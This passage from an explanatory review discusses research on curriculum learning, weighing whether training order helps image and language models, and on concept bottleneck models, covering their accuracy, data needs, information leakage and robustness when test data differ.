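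Another of their findings may explain why the order mattered so little. Under ordinary training, networks with similar architectures learned the same images early and the same ones late. If a network already learns easy images before hard ones when the data are shuffled, sorting the data may add nothing.

### Reordering text for language models

Wu and colleagues chose short training and noisy labels to imitate large language models, which are usually trained on messy data and on each piece of text only once. Researchers have since tested language models directly. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of web text. They sorted the text by one of six measures of difficulty, including length, readability and variety of vocabulary, and compared each order with a random shuffle of the same text.

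Five of the six orders gave higher average scores than the baseline on eight benchmarks during roughly the first 4 billion tokens. The gap then narrowed, and most models finished level with the baseline or slightly above it. Sorting by variety of vocabulary did best, with a peak score 1.8 per cent above the baseline's after 17.9 per cent fewer steps. Sorting by length reached about the same accuracy as the baseline in 27.5 per cent fewer steps.

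The study's headline range is 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps, but the upper end comes from a different experiment, in which the model reached only 99.5 per cent of the baseline's best score. In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew new text from a large pool in ten groups of increasing difficulty. Some of these runs changed the mix of text as well as its order. Their quadratic schedule takes about 24 per cent of the tokens from the hardest group and less than 1 per cent from the easiest, so a gain over random sampling could come from the choice of text rather than its order.

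They tested this explanation for three of the curricula by shuffling the text each model had seen before its best score and training again. The shuffled text still beat the random baseline but did worse than the sorted text, so part of the benefit comes from which text the model saw and the rest from its order.

The most lasting gain came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. Models trained on 10 billion sorted tokens and then 10 billion shuffled ones finished up to 3.5 per cent ahead of a model trained on shuffled text throughout. With 100 billion tokens in total, the advantage was about 3.1 per cent. This is the best evidence here that order can raise final accuracy as well as speed up learning, although the 3.5 per cent figure comes from continuing with the best checkpoint of the first phase, and continuing with the last one gave 2.6 per cent.

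Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained for much longer in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* and found a different pattern. They cut a fixed collection of text into samples of 2,048 tokens and sorted them by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by variety of verbs. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, and compared random order with the verb-variety order at 1 billion weights.

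No curriculum raised accuracy in every case. On tests of grammar, sorting the training data by verbs raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but gave no benefit for models with 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most three" by about 14 points.

Training order mainly affected the stability of small models. Models with up to 160 million weights began to deteriorate late in training when the data was in random order, while sorted runs largely avoided the associated changes in their output layers. In the smallest models, random order also made gradients vary more between batches, relative to the average gradient. These differences had narrowed by 410 million weights. Reversing the verb order in a small model removed much of that order's accuracy advantage, so the direction of sorting mattered too.

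The amount of training may explain the contrast between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues' main runs used 20 tokens per weight, whereas Elgaar and Amiri's smallest model received over 21,000, far more than it had the capacity to learn from. At 10 to 60 billion tokens, their training orders looked similar too.

Neither study perfectly isolates the effect of difficulty. In Elgaar and Amiri's data, the lowest-scoring samples, which came first, included a lot of computer code and structured data. Sorting by word frequency moved code towards the beginning and ordinary web pages towards the end. The examples were the same in every run, so the effects come from order, but they may reflect when each kind of text appeared in training.

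A smaller experiment also found that training order affected stability. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained a language model to design neural networks. Random order matched or exceeded the curriculum's best score at three of five stages, but its results varied more, and after one pass none of its 15 designs worked.

### The learning rate can reverse the result

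In ordinary training the size of each weight change depends on the learning rate, which usually falls towards zero. The update at step t is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η_t g_t,

where θ stands for the weights, g_t is the gradient and η_t is the learning rate. Whatever comes last in a curriculum therefore has the least influence per example. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, used a standard schedule in which η falls from 0.003 to 0.00001, so a gradient of the same size moves the weights 300 times less at the end than at the peak.

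They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, sorted from low to high quality. Sorted order clearly beat random order on high-quality held-out text when the learning rate was constant, but most of that advantage disappeared when the rate fell during training. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks. In the last row, the final model is a weighted average of the last six saved versions, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates.

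| Learning rate | Random order | Rising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout training | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Falls only near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaging | 49.94 | 50.95 |

With averaging, changing only the order adds about one point. But the gain is only 0.39 points over the best random-order run in the table, which used a different schedule, and this gain may be partly noise. Luo and colleagues raised the advantage over standard random-order training to 1.64 per cent by combining averaging with a milder fall in the learning rate. Those two runs differ in more than their order, so this figure measures the effect of the whole recipe.

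Earlier curricula may have looked weak because researchers tested them with settings tuned for shuffled data. Zhang and colleagues report using a fixed learning rate, which might have favoured their curricula. However, Luo and colleagues cite the same study as an example of disappointing results under a falling rate.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) describes a complete reversal. A model with 630 million weights trained first on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which a fixed share was mathematical text. If that share is 10 per cent, the mathematical text can fill the last tenth of the second phase or make up half of the last fifth, with the same totals either way.

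Spreading the mathematics out gave a lower final error on mathematical text when the learning rate fell throughout the phase, but saving it all for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. The lowest errors came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and reducing it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, the best results came when the rate was reduced over the last 10 to 40 per cent of the period containing mathematics.

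High-quality data sometimes helps most when it comes before the end of training, although developers often put it last. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) retrained a model several times, placing the same high-quality text in a different tenth of the run each time. With schedules that lower the learning rate in steps, the best position could be well before the end.

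These results are about how strongly a model retains text that resembles the test. They could occur even if web text taught none of the skills that mathematics builds on, so they are only weak evidence that learning simple concepts first helps.

### Learning from a child's amount of text

If curricula save data, they should help most when data are scarce. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is a generous estimate of how many words a child hears by about age 12. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40 per cent of the words in the first competition, held in 2023, came from sources made or suitable for children, such as children's books and simplified encyclopedia articles.

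The organisers received 31 papers, and many of the teams tried curricula. Warstadt and colleagues judged these attempts "largely unsuccessful", with modest improvements in some cases. One team tested a range of curricula systematically and found few gains over training without them. The best models overall used an improved Transformer architecture and outperformed a model trained on trillions of words. The winner in the track with the loosest rules trained on one source at a time and shuffled the sources before each pass, an unusual order but not one that ran from easy to hard.

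A limit on training words does not limit computation, because a model can train on the same words many times. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between a model's performance and the computation used to train it. A curriculum that makes training faster therefore offers little advantage to a team that can train for longer. The challenge's 2025 rules allowed at most ten passes through the data but still set no limit on computation.

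*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the strongest systems in the 2025 competition. Among models trained on 10 million words, the winner on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and its developers changed which words it had to fill in as training went on. This resembles a curriculum, but it changes the training task instead of the order of the text.

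*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports a more favourable result from sorting examples by their measured effect on a model's learning. This order beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points for one type of model and 4.62 for another. Both figures are the best among several combinations of curriculum and dataset, so the typical gain is probably smaller. They still suggest that some BabyLM curricula failed because their designers judged difficulty by human standards.

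### Skills that depend on simpler skills

For some tasks, whether a network learns at all depends on simple examples. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether developers can train a specialised model on its speciality alone. They built a task from parity problems, in which the network must tell whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Gradient descent struggles with these problems. Each input has 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit selects its own set of four task bits. The answer is the parity of four bits if one control bit is on, and of 16 bits if all four are on.

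The researchers trained 40 networks on equal numbers of examples of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, usually within the first 200 million. The researchers trained another 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it in 2 billion examples. A network that succeeded after 200 million mixed examples had seen 40 million examples of the combined task, so the networks trained on that task alone failed with 50 times as many examples of it.

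As with the staircase functions, the small parities are far easier to find than the large one. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. In line with this, networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

The examples came in a constant, unsorted mixture, and the networks still learned the simple tasks first. The benefit came from including simple examples in the data, not from their order, as in the proofs about lopsided parity data. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* likewise saves labels by creating shorter problems, not by rearranging long ones. Sorting web text may achieve so little because a broad collection already contains simple examples throughout, and a network can learn from them as soon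 as it is able to.

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and do not know how common such strong dependence is in practice. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text first. Even when training included the simple tasks, 13 of the 40 networks failed.

### Why order may matter more to people

Dekker (2021), in *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning*, compared people and networks. When people learned to sort items that varied continuously, starting with typical examples of each category helped. Dekker attributes this partly to noise in how people represent what they see. A typical example lies far from the boundary between categories, so a small distortion is less likely to make it look like it belongs to the wrong one. This resembles Wu and colleagues' result with scrambled labels, where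 easy examples were also more likely to be labelled correctly. A network that receives exactly the same pixel values on every pass has less need for protection against perceptual noise.

Training order can also affect which rule people learn. In tasks where people had to combine several cues, the properties emphasised in training predicted the kind of rule they later used.

Dekker's final experiment comes closest to testing whether order improves transfer. People learned several rules and then had to apply them in new combinations. They benefited from practising one rule at a time, while standard neural networks did not. Models with an explicitly modular structure were sensitive to the order of training and generalised in some of the same ways as people. Learning parts separately may therefore help with new combinations only if the learner can keep the parts separate. The language-model studies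 don't settle this because they mostly report average benchmark scores or errors on held-out text, which don't show whether a model has reused a simple skill in a new combination.

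## Concept bottleneck models: accuracy and data needs

A concept bottleneck model separates the parts of a task by giving one layer a unit for each named concept and computing its answer from that layer alone.

Koh and colleagues studied concept bottleneck models systematically in 2020, but the idea is older. They cite systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals by first predicting their attributes. End-to-end networks soon outperformed those systems, which left the impression that relying on human concepts reduces accuracy. The 2020 experiments tested whether it still did when both kinds of model used the same modern network.

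### Three ways to train a bottleneck

To build a bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary image network, resize one layer to k units for k concepts, and add a penalty when a unit's output differs from its concept's label. Let L_C be the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the final answer. Summed over training images x with concept labels c and answers y, the three versions described earlier minimise these errors:

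- **Independent:** L_C(g(x), c) to train g, and L_Y(f(c), y) to train f.
- **Sequential:** L_C(g(x), c) to train g, then L_Y(f(g(x)), y) to train f while g stays fixed.
- **Joint:** L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c) to train g and f together.

In the independent version, f does not receive g's predictions until the test. On birds, g got 3.4 per cent of the attributes wrong, or about four of the 112 for each photograph. If these mistakes were independent, g would get every attribute right for only about one photograph in 50. In the other two versions, f can adapt to such mistakes during training.

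### Accuracy on x-rays and birds

The x-ray dataset contains 36,369 knee images from 4,172 patients. The task is to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. The ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, are signs that radiologists use to grade the disease. Radiologists had recorded 18 such signs, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were absent from at least 95 per cent of the training images, because including them made the bottleneck models' grades less accurate.

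The bird dataset is the one described earlier. For both tasks, the researchers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so the experiments measure how well a network with general visual features adapts to a new task.

The table shows errors on new images. The x-ray figures are root mean square errors, in grades, and the bird figures are the percentages of images assigned to the wrong species.

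| Model | X-ray error | Bird error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Standard end-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| End-to-end without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3 |
| Multitask control | 0.425 | 16.2 |

The sequential and joint bottlenecks did slightly better than the standard model on x-rays, but all three bottlenecks did worse on birds. The standard model has a layer as narrow as the bottleneck and did about as well as the version without it, so the layer's size doesn't explain the drop. Accuracy fell only when that layer had to represent the attributes.

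The results suggest that training on concept labels improved accuracy but the bottleneck did not. The most informative comparison is with the multitask control, which was trained on the same concept labels as the bottleneck models but did not have to base its answer on the predicted concepts. On birds, it had the lowest error, at 16.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the standard model and at least 19.9 per cent for the bottleneck models. On x-rays, it achieved about 70 per cent of the best bottleneck model's improvement over the standard model, and the remaining difference of 0.007 is within the variation between training runs.

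Koh and colleagues left the multitask model out of their later comparisons because editing its predicted concepts has no effect on its answer. If a radiologist sees that a bottleneck model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that concept and the grade changes with it. Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The ability to correct concepts is a practical advantage of bottlenecks, but it depends on someone supplying extra information about each test image, much as Treger and Ullman supplied the animacy label.

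### A quarter of the x-rays

Koh and colleagues measured data needs by retraining the models on random portions of each dataset. On x-rays, the sequential bottleneck needed about 25 per cent of the data, or roughly 5,300 training images instead of 21,340, to match the standard model trained on all of it. On birds, no bottleneck reduced data needs by a comparable amount. The joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard model when data were scarce, and the other two bottlenecks were less accurate than both at every training set size.

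The x-ray result is the best evidence in this experiment that concepts save data, but the paper gives no figure for the multitask control on smaller portions of the data. That control came close to the bottlenecks on the full dataset, so it too might have needed only a quarter of the x-rays to match the standard model. The saving would then come from the concept labels alone. The researchers also reused the training settings that worked best on the full dataset, and the standard model might have done better on smaller portions with settings chosen for them.

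The saving is also in x-rays, not patients. Each patient contributed almost nine images on average, from two knees and up to five visits. If the researchers drew individual images at random, a quarter of the images would still include about nine in ten of the patients. A hospital that recruited only a quarter as many patients might not get the same result.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the price of the concept labels. A quarter of the images with 11 labels each comes to about 59,000 labels, compared with 21,340 for the standard model. Suppose an x-ray with its grade costs one unit and each concept label costs a. The bottleneck's data then cost

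0.25 × (1 + 10a),

which is less than the standard model's cost of 1 as long as a is below 0.3. In this dataset, a concept label probably costs much less than that. Two radiologists graded each x-ray, with a third to settle certain disagreements, while a single radiologist recorded most of the concepts.

Some of the concept labels also came from the grades. Radiologists recorded most concepts only for patients who had osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the dataset's users filled in zeros, assuming that people without the disease had none of its signs. This reduces the labelling work, but it also means that part of what g learns from the concept labels restates the final answer.

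For birds, concepts could be labelled once per species instead of once per photograph. Crowdworkers judged 312 attributes for every photograph, about 3.7 million judgements in total. Majority voting and the removal of rare attributes reduced these to a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, or 22,400 entries. An ornithologist could fill in such a table once, however many photographs there were. So concept labels might be worth having for birds even if they only slightly reduce the number of images needed, although the multitask model could use the same table and was more accurate.

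Several differences could explain why the bottleneck reduced the data needed only on x-rays. The linear analysis described earlier predicts a large reduction when there are few concepts and their labels are less noisy than the answer. The x-ray task has ten concepts, compared with 112 in the bird task. The x-ray concept labels also describe individual images, while the bird concept labels describe whole species. Two datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

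### How information leaks through a concept

A bottleneck model can also be accurate for reasons that have little to do with its concepts. Suppose a model must identify four equally common species using one concept, "red breast". Robins and bullfinches have a red breast, and sparrows and crows do not. Given the true concept label, the species predictor f can only narrow the choice to two species, so it is right half the time.

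However, g usually outputs a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose it gives 0.95 for every robin, 0.85 for every bullfinch, 0.15 for every sparrow and 0.05 for every crow. Rounded to yes or no, all of these predictions are correct. But the exact number also identifies the species, so f can be right every time. This is leakage, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

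I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where c is the yes-or-no concept, ĉ is the predicted probability and H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. In the example, one bit of uncertainty remains after the yes-or-no label and none after the exact probability, so the leakage is one bit.

Joint training rewards this leakage. If f receives only whether the breast is red, its average error L_Y, measured by the usual logarithmic penalty, cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. With the leaked information, it can fall almost to zero. The concept predictions become slightly less confident. The coded probabilities raise the average L_C to 0.11, from the 0.05 that results from giving 0.95 to both red-breasted species and 0.05 to both others. At λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds only 0.0006 to the total error. Even at λ = 1, leaking would lower the total.

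Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage on the x-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models with a single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, and the best did about as well as the standard end-to-end model. The single unit in these joint models therefore carried far more information about the grade than its concept contains.

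With independent and sequential training, the errors were much closer to those from the true concept. The model that needed only a quarter of the x-rays was trained sequentially, so leakage caused by joint training can't explain its data saving. Margeloiu and colleagues also found that the true values of all ten concepts together predict the grade with an error of only 0.16. The concept list is therefore nearly complete, and most of the bottleneck models' error comes from predicting the concepts from the x-ray.

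However, leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true label for both concepts was always "no". A model that used only these labels could do no better than 50 per cent accuracy, but the sequential model reached 69 per cent.

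It could do this because a predicted probability reflects how close an image is to the concept's boundary. For example, a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher score for "4". Although g never trained on the odd-or-even labels, its scores kept enough information about the digits' shapes for f to use.

Adding a spare unit for missing concepts did not keep other information out of the named ones either. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a joint model to predict whether at least two of three hidden quantities were positive. They gave it labels for only two of the signs and tested it with and without a spare unit for the third. The spare unit did not reliably learn the missing sign and sometimes picked up information about the other two.

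Several later designs also leak. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, left some image properties off the concept list and measured how much the bottleneck layer revealed about them beyond what the listed concepts implied. On bird images, the layer removed 3.8 per cent of the uncertainty about the omitted properties, the same as in an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, it removed 18.5 per cent, compared with 19.8 per cent in an ordinary network. On one set of artificial images, the bottleneck reduced leakage from 45.5 to 18.1 per cent.

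They attribute this to the training penalty, which pushes each unit to encode its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. A jointly trained bottleneck that leaks is then much like the multitask control, because the concept labels influence what the network learns but the answer can still depend on other information. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts alone are enough for the task.

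### The price of stopping leakage

The simplest fix is to train f on the true concepts and pass it only yes-or-no predictions at test time, which blocks codes like the one in the four-species example. According to Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, this lowers accuracy because the two parts cannot exchange information during training. Extra information can also still get through the bottleneck. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together preserve a surprising amount of information about the digits.

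Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty for information in each unit that its concept does not explain. In practice, the model predicts a unit's value from the true concept label, and the penalty grows with the squared error of that prediction. In the four-species example, robins and bullfinches share a concept label, so the penalty pushes their values together until f can no longer distinguish them.

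The table shows accuracy with an ordinary bottleneck and with the strongest version of this penalty.

| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck (%) | Strong penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (images of simple objects) | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (images of simple objects) | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the two datasets of simple objects, the concepts contain little information about the answer, so nearly all of the bottleneck's accuracy came from leakage. On the other three datasets, the strong penalty removed at most half of the measured leakage and lowered accuracy by about two to four percentage points. A weak penalty did not lower accuracy on the bird dataset, but it barely reduced the leakage.

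Another approach keeps the yes-or-no concepts and recovers accuracy by modelling how they occur together. A bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too, but a standard bottleneck predicts each attribute separately. Earlier repairs predicted the concepts one after another, or gave their scores a joint bell-shaped distribution. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, describes each image as a mixture of typical profiles:

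p(c | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) × Π_j p(c_j | k, x).

Here π_k(x) is the probability that the image fits profile k, and the concepts c_j are independent within a profile. Suppose a black profile and a brown one are equally likely for a photograph. A black crown and a black throat each have probability 0.9 under the black profile and 0.1 under the brown one, so the probability of a black throat is 0.5. If a user confirms that the crown is black, the probability of the black profile rises to 0.9 and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.82.

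In Park's experiments on identifying bird species, an ordinary bottleneck that passes on probabilities was 67.5 per cent accurate, one that passes on only yes or no was 67.3 per cent accurate, and the profile model was 72.4 per cent accurate. So a bottleneck can become more accurate without passing extra information through the concept scores. But the main comparison contains no end-to-end model, and the networks differ from those of Koh and colleagues, so the figures do not show whether the profile model closes the accuracy gap with end-to-end models.

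Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 48 per cent of species. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unlabelled units identified 73 per cent, and it predicted the concepts almost as well.

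The usual objection is that users can no longer correct such a model, because f may ignore the concepts and rely on the extra units. Espinosa Zarlenga addresses this by also penalising, during training, the error in the answer after all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values. With this penalty, correcting the concepts improved the model's answers. The model's five most influential units for each species also included, on average, 4.3 of the five concepts that mattered most in the independent bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

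The extra 25 percentage points are a good reason to use leaky models in practice, but they are weak evidence for concept decomposition because they come from information outside the named concepts. Like the multitask control, the leaky model benefits from being able to use such information.

### Concepts without human labels

Since 2023, many bottleneck models have not used human concept labels. Typically, a language model lists visual features of each category, and a network trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, scores how well each feature fits each image. These scores replace the human labels, so adding concepts takes little extra work. However, the scores are less reliable than careful human labels, because CLIP may give a high score to a feature that typically goes with a category but isn't visible in the image.

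Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that the concepts in several of these models hardly matter. An image network turns an image into a list of numbers, e. One matrix, W_c, turns e into concept scores, and another, W_f, turns those into scores for the categories. The result is

W_f(W_c e) = (W_f W_c)e = We,

which is the same as applying a single matrix W to the image features. With enough concepts, this model can compute anything that a linear classifier without concepts can compute. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and, separately, with terms from Roman law. On a set of 100 ImageNet categories, such models still got over 85 per cent of images right.

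To prevent this, the researchers put a simple non-linear step between image features and concept scores, so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. Accuracy was then about 25 percentage points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts. It was still far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing, so the concept names do not account for all of the model's accuracy.

The repaired model was also less accurate than a linear classifier trained directly on the image features, scoring 82.3 per cent on the 100 ImageNet categories compared with the classifier's 91.3 per cent. Tapli and colleagues narrowed the gap by also training the model to imitate the classifier's scores, which raised its accuracy to 85.5 per cent. On photographs of places, imitation raised accuracy from 33.6 to 35.4 per cent, compared with 47.3 per cent for the classifier. Better features helped much more.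 With the strongest image network and the best source of concept scores, the bottleneck reached 96.1 per cent on the ImageNet categories and the classifier 96.6 per cent. They warn that models trained by imitation still need checking for leakage.

The number of concepts also matters, because a model that uses dozens for each category has many ways to pass on extra information. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) compared models limited to a few concepts per category. On the full ImageNet collection of 1,000 categories, a linear model scored 41 per cent with five concepts per category and 62 per cent with ten. The paper's own method replaces the straight-line effect of each concept with a curve, so a concept's effect can grow sharply once its score passes some level. This method scored 61 and 67 per cent with five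 and ten concepts respectively.

Bénard and colleagues also tested leakage by adding irrelevant concepts whose scores contained traces of relevant ones. With five concepts per category, the irrelevant concepts made up 42 to 78 per cent of those selected by the linear models, depending on the dataset, and 0 to 24 per cent of those selected by the curved models. On birds, however, the linear model was slightly more accurate. They attribute this to the small number of training images, about 30 per species, which favours simpler models. The curved models, which combine concepts more faithfully, may therefore need more data.

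Other methods discover concepts inside a network that has already been trained. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) describes one that works for both images and text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's internal activity as a large set of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. These patterns are candidate concepts, unnamed at first. To choose among them, the method uses guidance from a "teacher", a black-box classifier trained on the same internal activity.

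In each round, the method fits the teacher's outputs as well as it can with the concepts chosen so far. If R is the part left unexplained and c_j lists how active candidate j is on each example, the candidate's score is

‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖.

A high score means the candidate is active on the examples where the current concepts fail to match the teacher. The method adds the highest-scoring candidate, retrains a simple predictor and repeats. To save time, it scores only candidates that are active in parts of the input that the teacher relies on but the current predictor doesn't. Naming the chosen concepts is the last step.

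Across six image datasets, this produced bottlenecks with an average of 145 concepts and accuracy only 0.4 percentage points below the teacher's. They were more accurate than the teacher on flowers and within two points of it on dog breeds and skin lesions. For text, Stammer and colleagues used the internal activity of the language model Gemma. A bottleneck with about 94 concepts sorted news articles by topic with 90.4 per cent accuracy, and one with 100 concepts identified the role of sentences in medical abstracts with 76.0 per cent accuracy. Both were within 0.2 points of their teachers.

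Bottleneck models can therefore now match black-box accuracy on a range of tasks, at least when both use the same fixed features. But the main experiments compare accuracy on fixed training sets, so they do not show whether these bottlenecks would learn a new task from fewer examples. The teacher also needs the task's labels before concept selection can begin, and the features come from networks already trained on very large collections of images or text.

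This method also learns the task first and then looks for concepts that reproduce the result, which is the reverse of the order Treger and Ullman proposed. Stammer and colleagues point out that the concepts will also reproduce the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises robins by the sky behind them, the method may well select "sky" as a concept.

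## Concept bottleneck models when the test data differ

Koh and colleagues also tested their models on TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset in which the backgrounds change between training and test. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In training, each species had its own randomly chosen kind of place. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so black-billed cuckoos, which had always appeared on forest paths, appeared in coffee shops.

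The standard end-to-end model misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test images, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6 per cent for the sequential one. The standard model had been the most accurate of the four on ordinary bird photographs, but the change of background made it the least accurate.

### Why shared concepts help

In training, each species appears against one kind of background, but a concept such as black wings is shared by many species and therefore appears against many backgrounds. Suppose all 200 species are equally common and 40 of them, including the cuckoo, have black wings. If only cuckoos appear on forest paths, a forest path has a correlation of 1 with "cuckoo" but only 0.14 with "black wings". To predict black wings from the background, a network would have to learn 40 kinds of background, whereas it could learn a single feature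 of the bird instead.

The protection is only partial, because every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, so the background in the training set still determines all 112 of them. The bottleneck models got about 7 per cent of the attributes wrong on TravelingBirds, or about eight per image, compared with 3 per cent on ordinary photographs. This suggests that the concept predictors had also learned to use the background to some extent. An attribute found in only one species would have no protection, because its label would be equivalent to the label for that species.

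Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. If the list had included "lives in woodland", for example, the concept predictor might well have learned to recognise forest paths. They also report no result for the multitask control on TravelingBirds, so the gain could come from the attribute labels alone, as most of the gain on ordinary x-rays did.

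A later study found a much smaller advantage. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, gave each bird species a background colour that appeared in 80 per cent of its training images but only 30 per cent of its test images. The standard model was right 27.7 per cent of the time and the three plain bottlenecks 30.8 to 32.9 per cent, though results varied by two or three points between runs. On faces, they made blonde hair a misleading cue for telling women from men. The joint bottleneck beat the standard model by about four points, but the independent and sequential ones did not. When they added noise, blur, snow and similar corruptions to the bird photographs, the plain bottlenecks averaged 61.8 to 63.4 per cent and the standard model 63.3.

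### Animals absent from training

Researchers first used attributes mainly to recognise categories with few or no training images. In 2009 Christoph Lampert, Hannes Nickisch and Stefan Harmeling trained attribute predictors on photographs of 40 kinds of animal. They then gave the system lists of attributes, but no photographs, for ten other kinds. The system predicted the attributes of each new photograph and chose the animal whose list matched best. It was right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

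An ordinary end-to-end classifier has no output for an animal that wasn't among its training classes, which gives attribute-based models an advantage. That advantage has narrowed because CLIP can compare a photograph with the words "a leopard" without a list of attributes or training for the task.

### Medical images from other hospitals

Medical datasets contain many accidental cues. If most of the sick patients in a dataset come from one hospital, a network can learn to recognise that hospital's scanner. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built ten tests around such cues, five with chest x-rays and five with skin lesions. In each test, the positive training images came from one group and the negative ones from another, such as Barcelona and Vienna, men and women, or older and younger patients. The test images reversed the pairing.

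Their bottleneck, KnoBo, gets its concepts from medical literature. A language model generates 150 yes-or-no questions from PubMed articles, such as whether an x-ray shows ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch in the lung. Another language model uses the clinical reports that accompany 377,110 separate x-rays to label each image for each concept. The researchers train a simple predictor for each concept on these labels. Only the final linear layer, which maps concepts to a diagnosis, is trained on the dataset with the misleading cue. A penalty discourages weights whose sign contradicts medical knowledge.

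The table shows average accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 50, and a model that still relies on the cue after it is reversed scores below that.

| Model | X-rays, same pairing | X-rays, reversed | Skin, same pairing | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end Transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 95.6 | 47.6 |
| Linear classifier on fixed features | 95.2 | 30.7 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| Concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 59.1 |
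| PCBM-h | 95.2 | 30.6 | 92.2 | 52.0 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 89.9 | 51.4 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 71.9 |

(The last figure is the mean of the five individual results. The paper's own summary gives 70.5.)

The model in the third row serves as the multitask control. Yang and colleagues trained it on the same concept data as KnoBo but let it make predictions without going through the concepts. It achieved about nine-tenths of KnoBo's improvement over the end-to-end model on reversed x-rays and a little under half on skin lesions. Most of the benefit on x-rays therefore came from the medical knowledge in the training data rather than the bottleneck.

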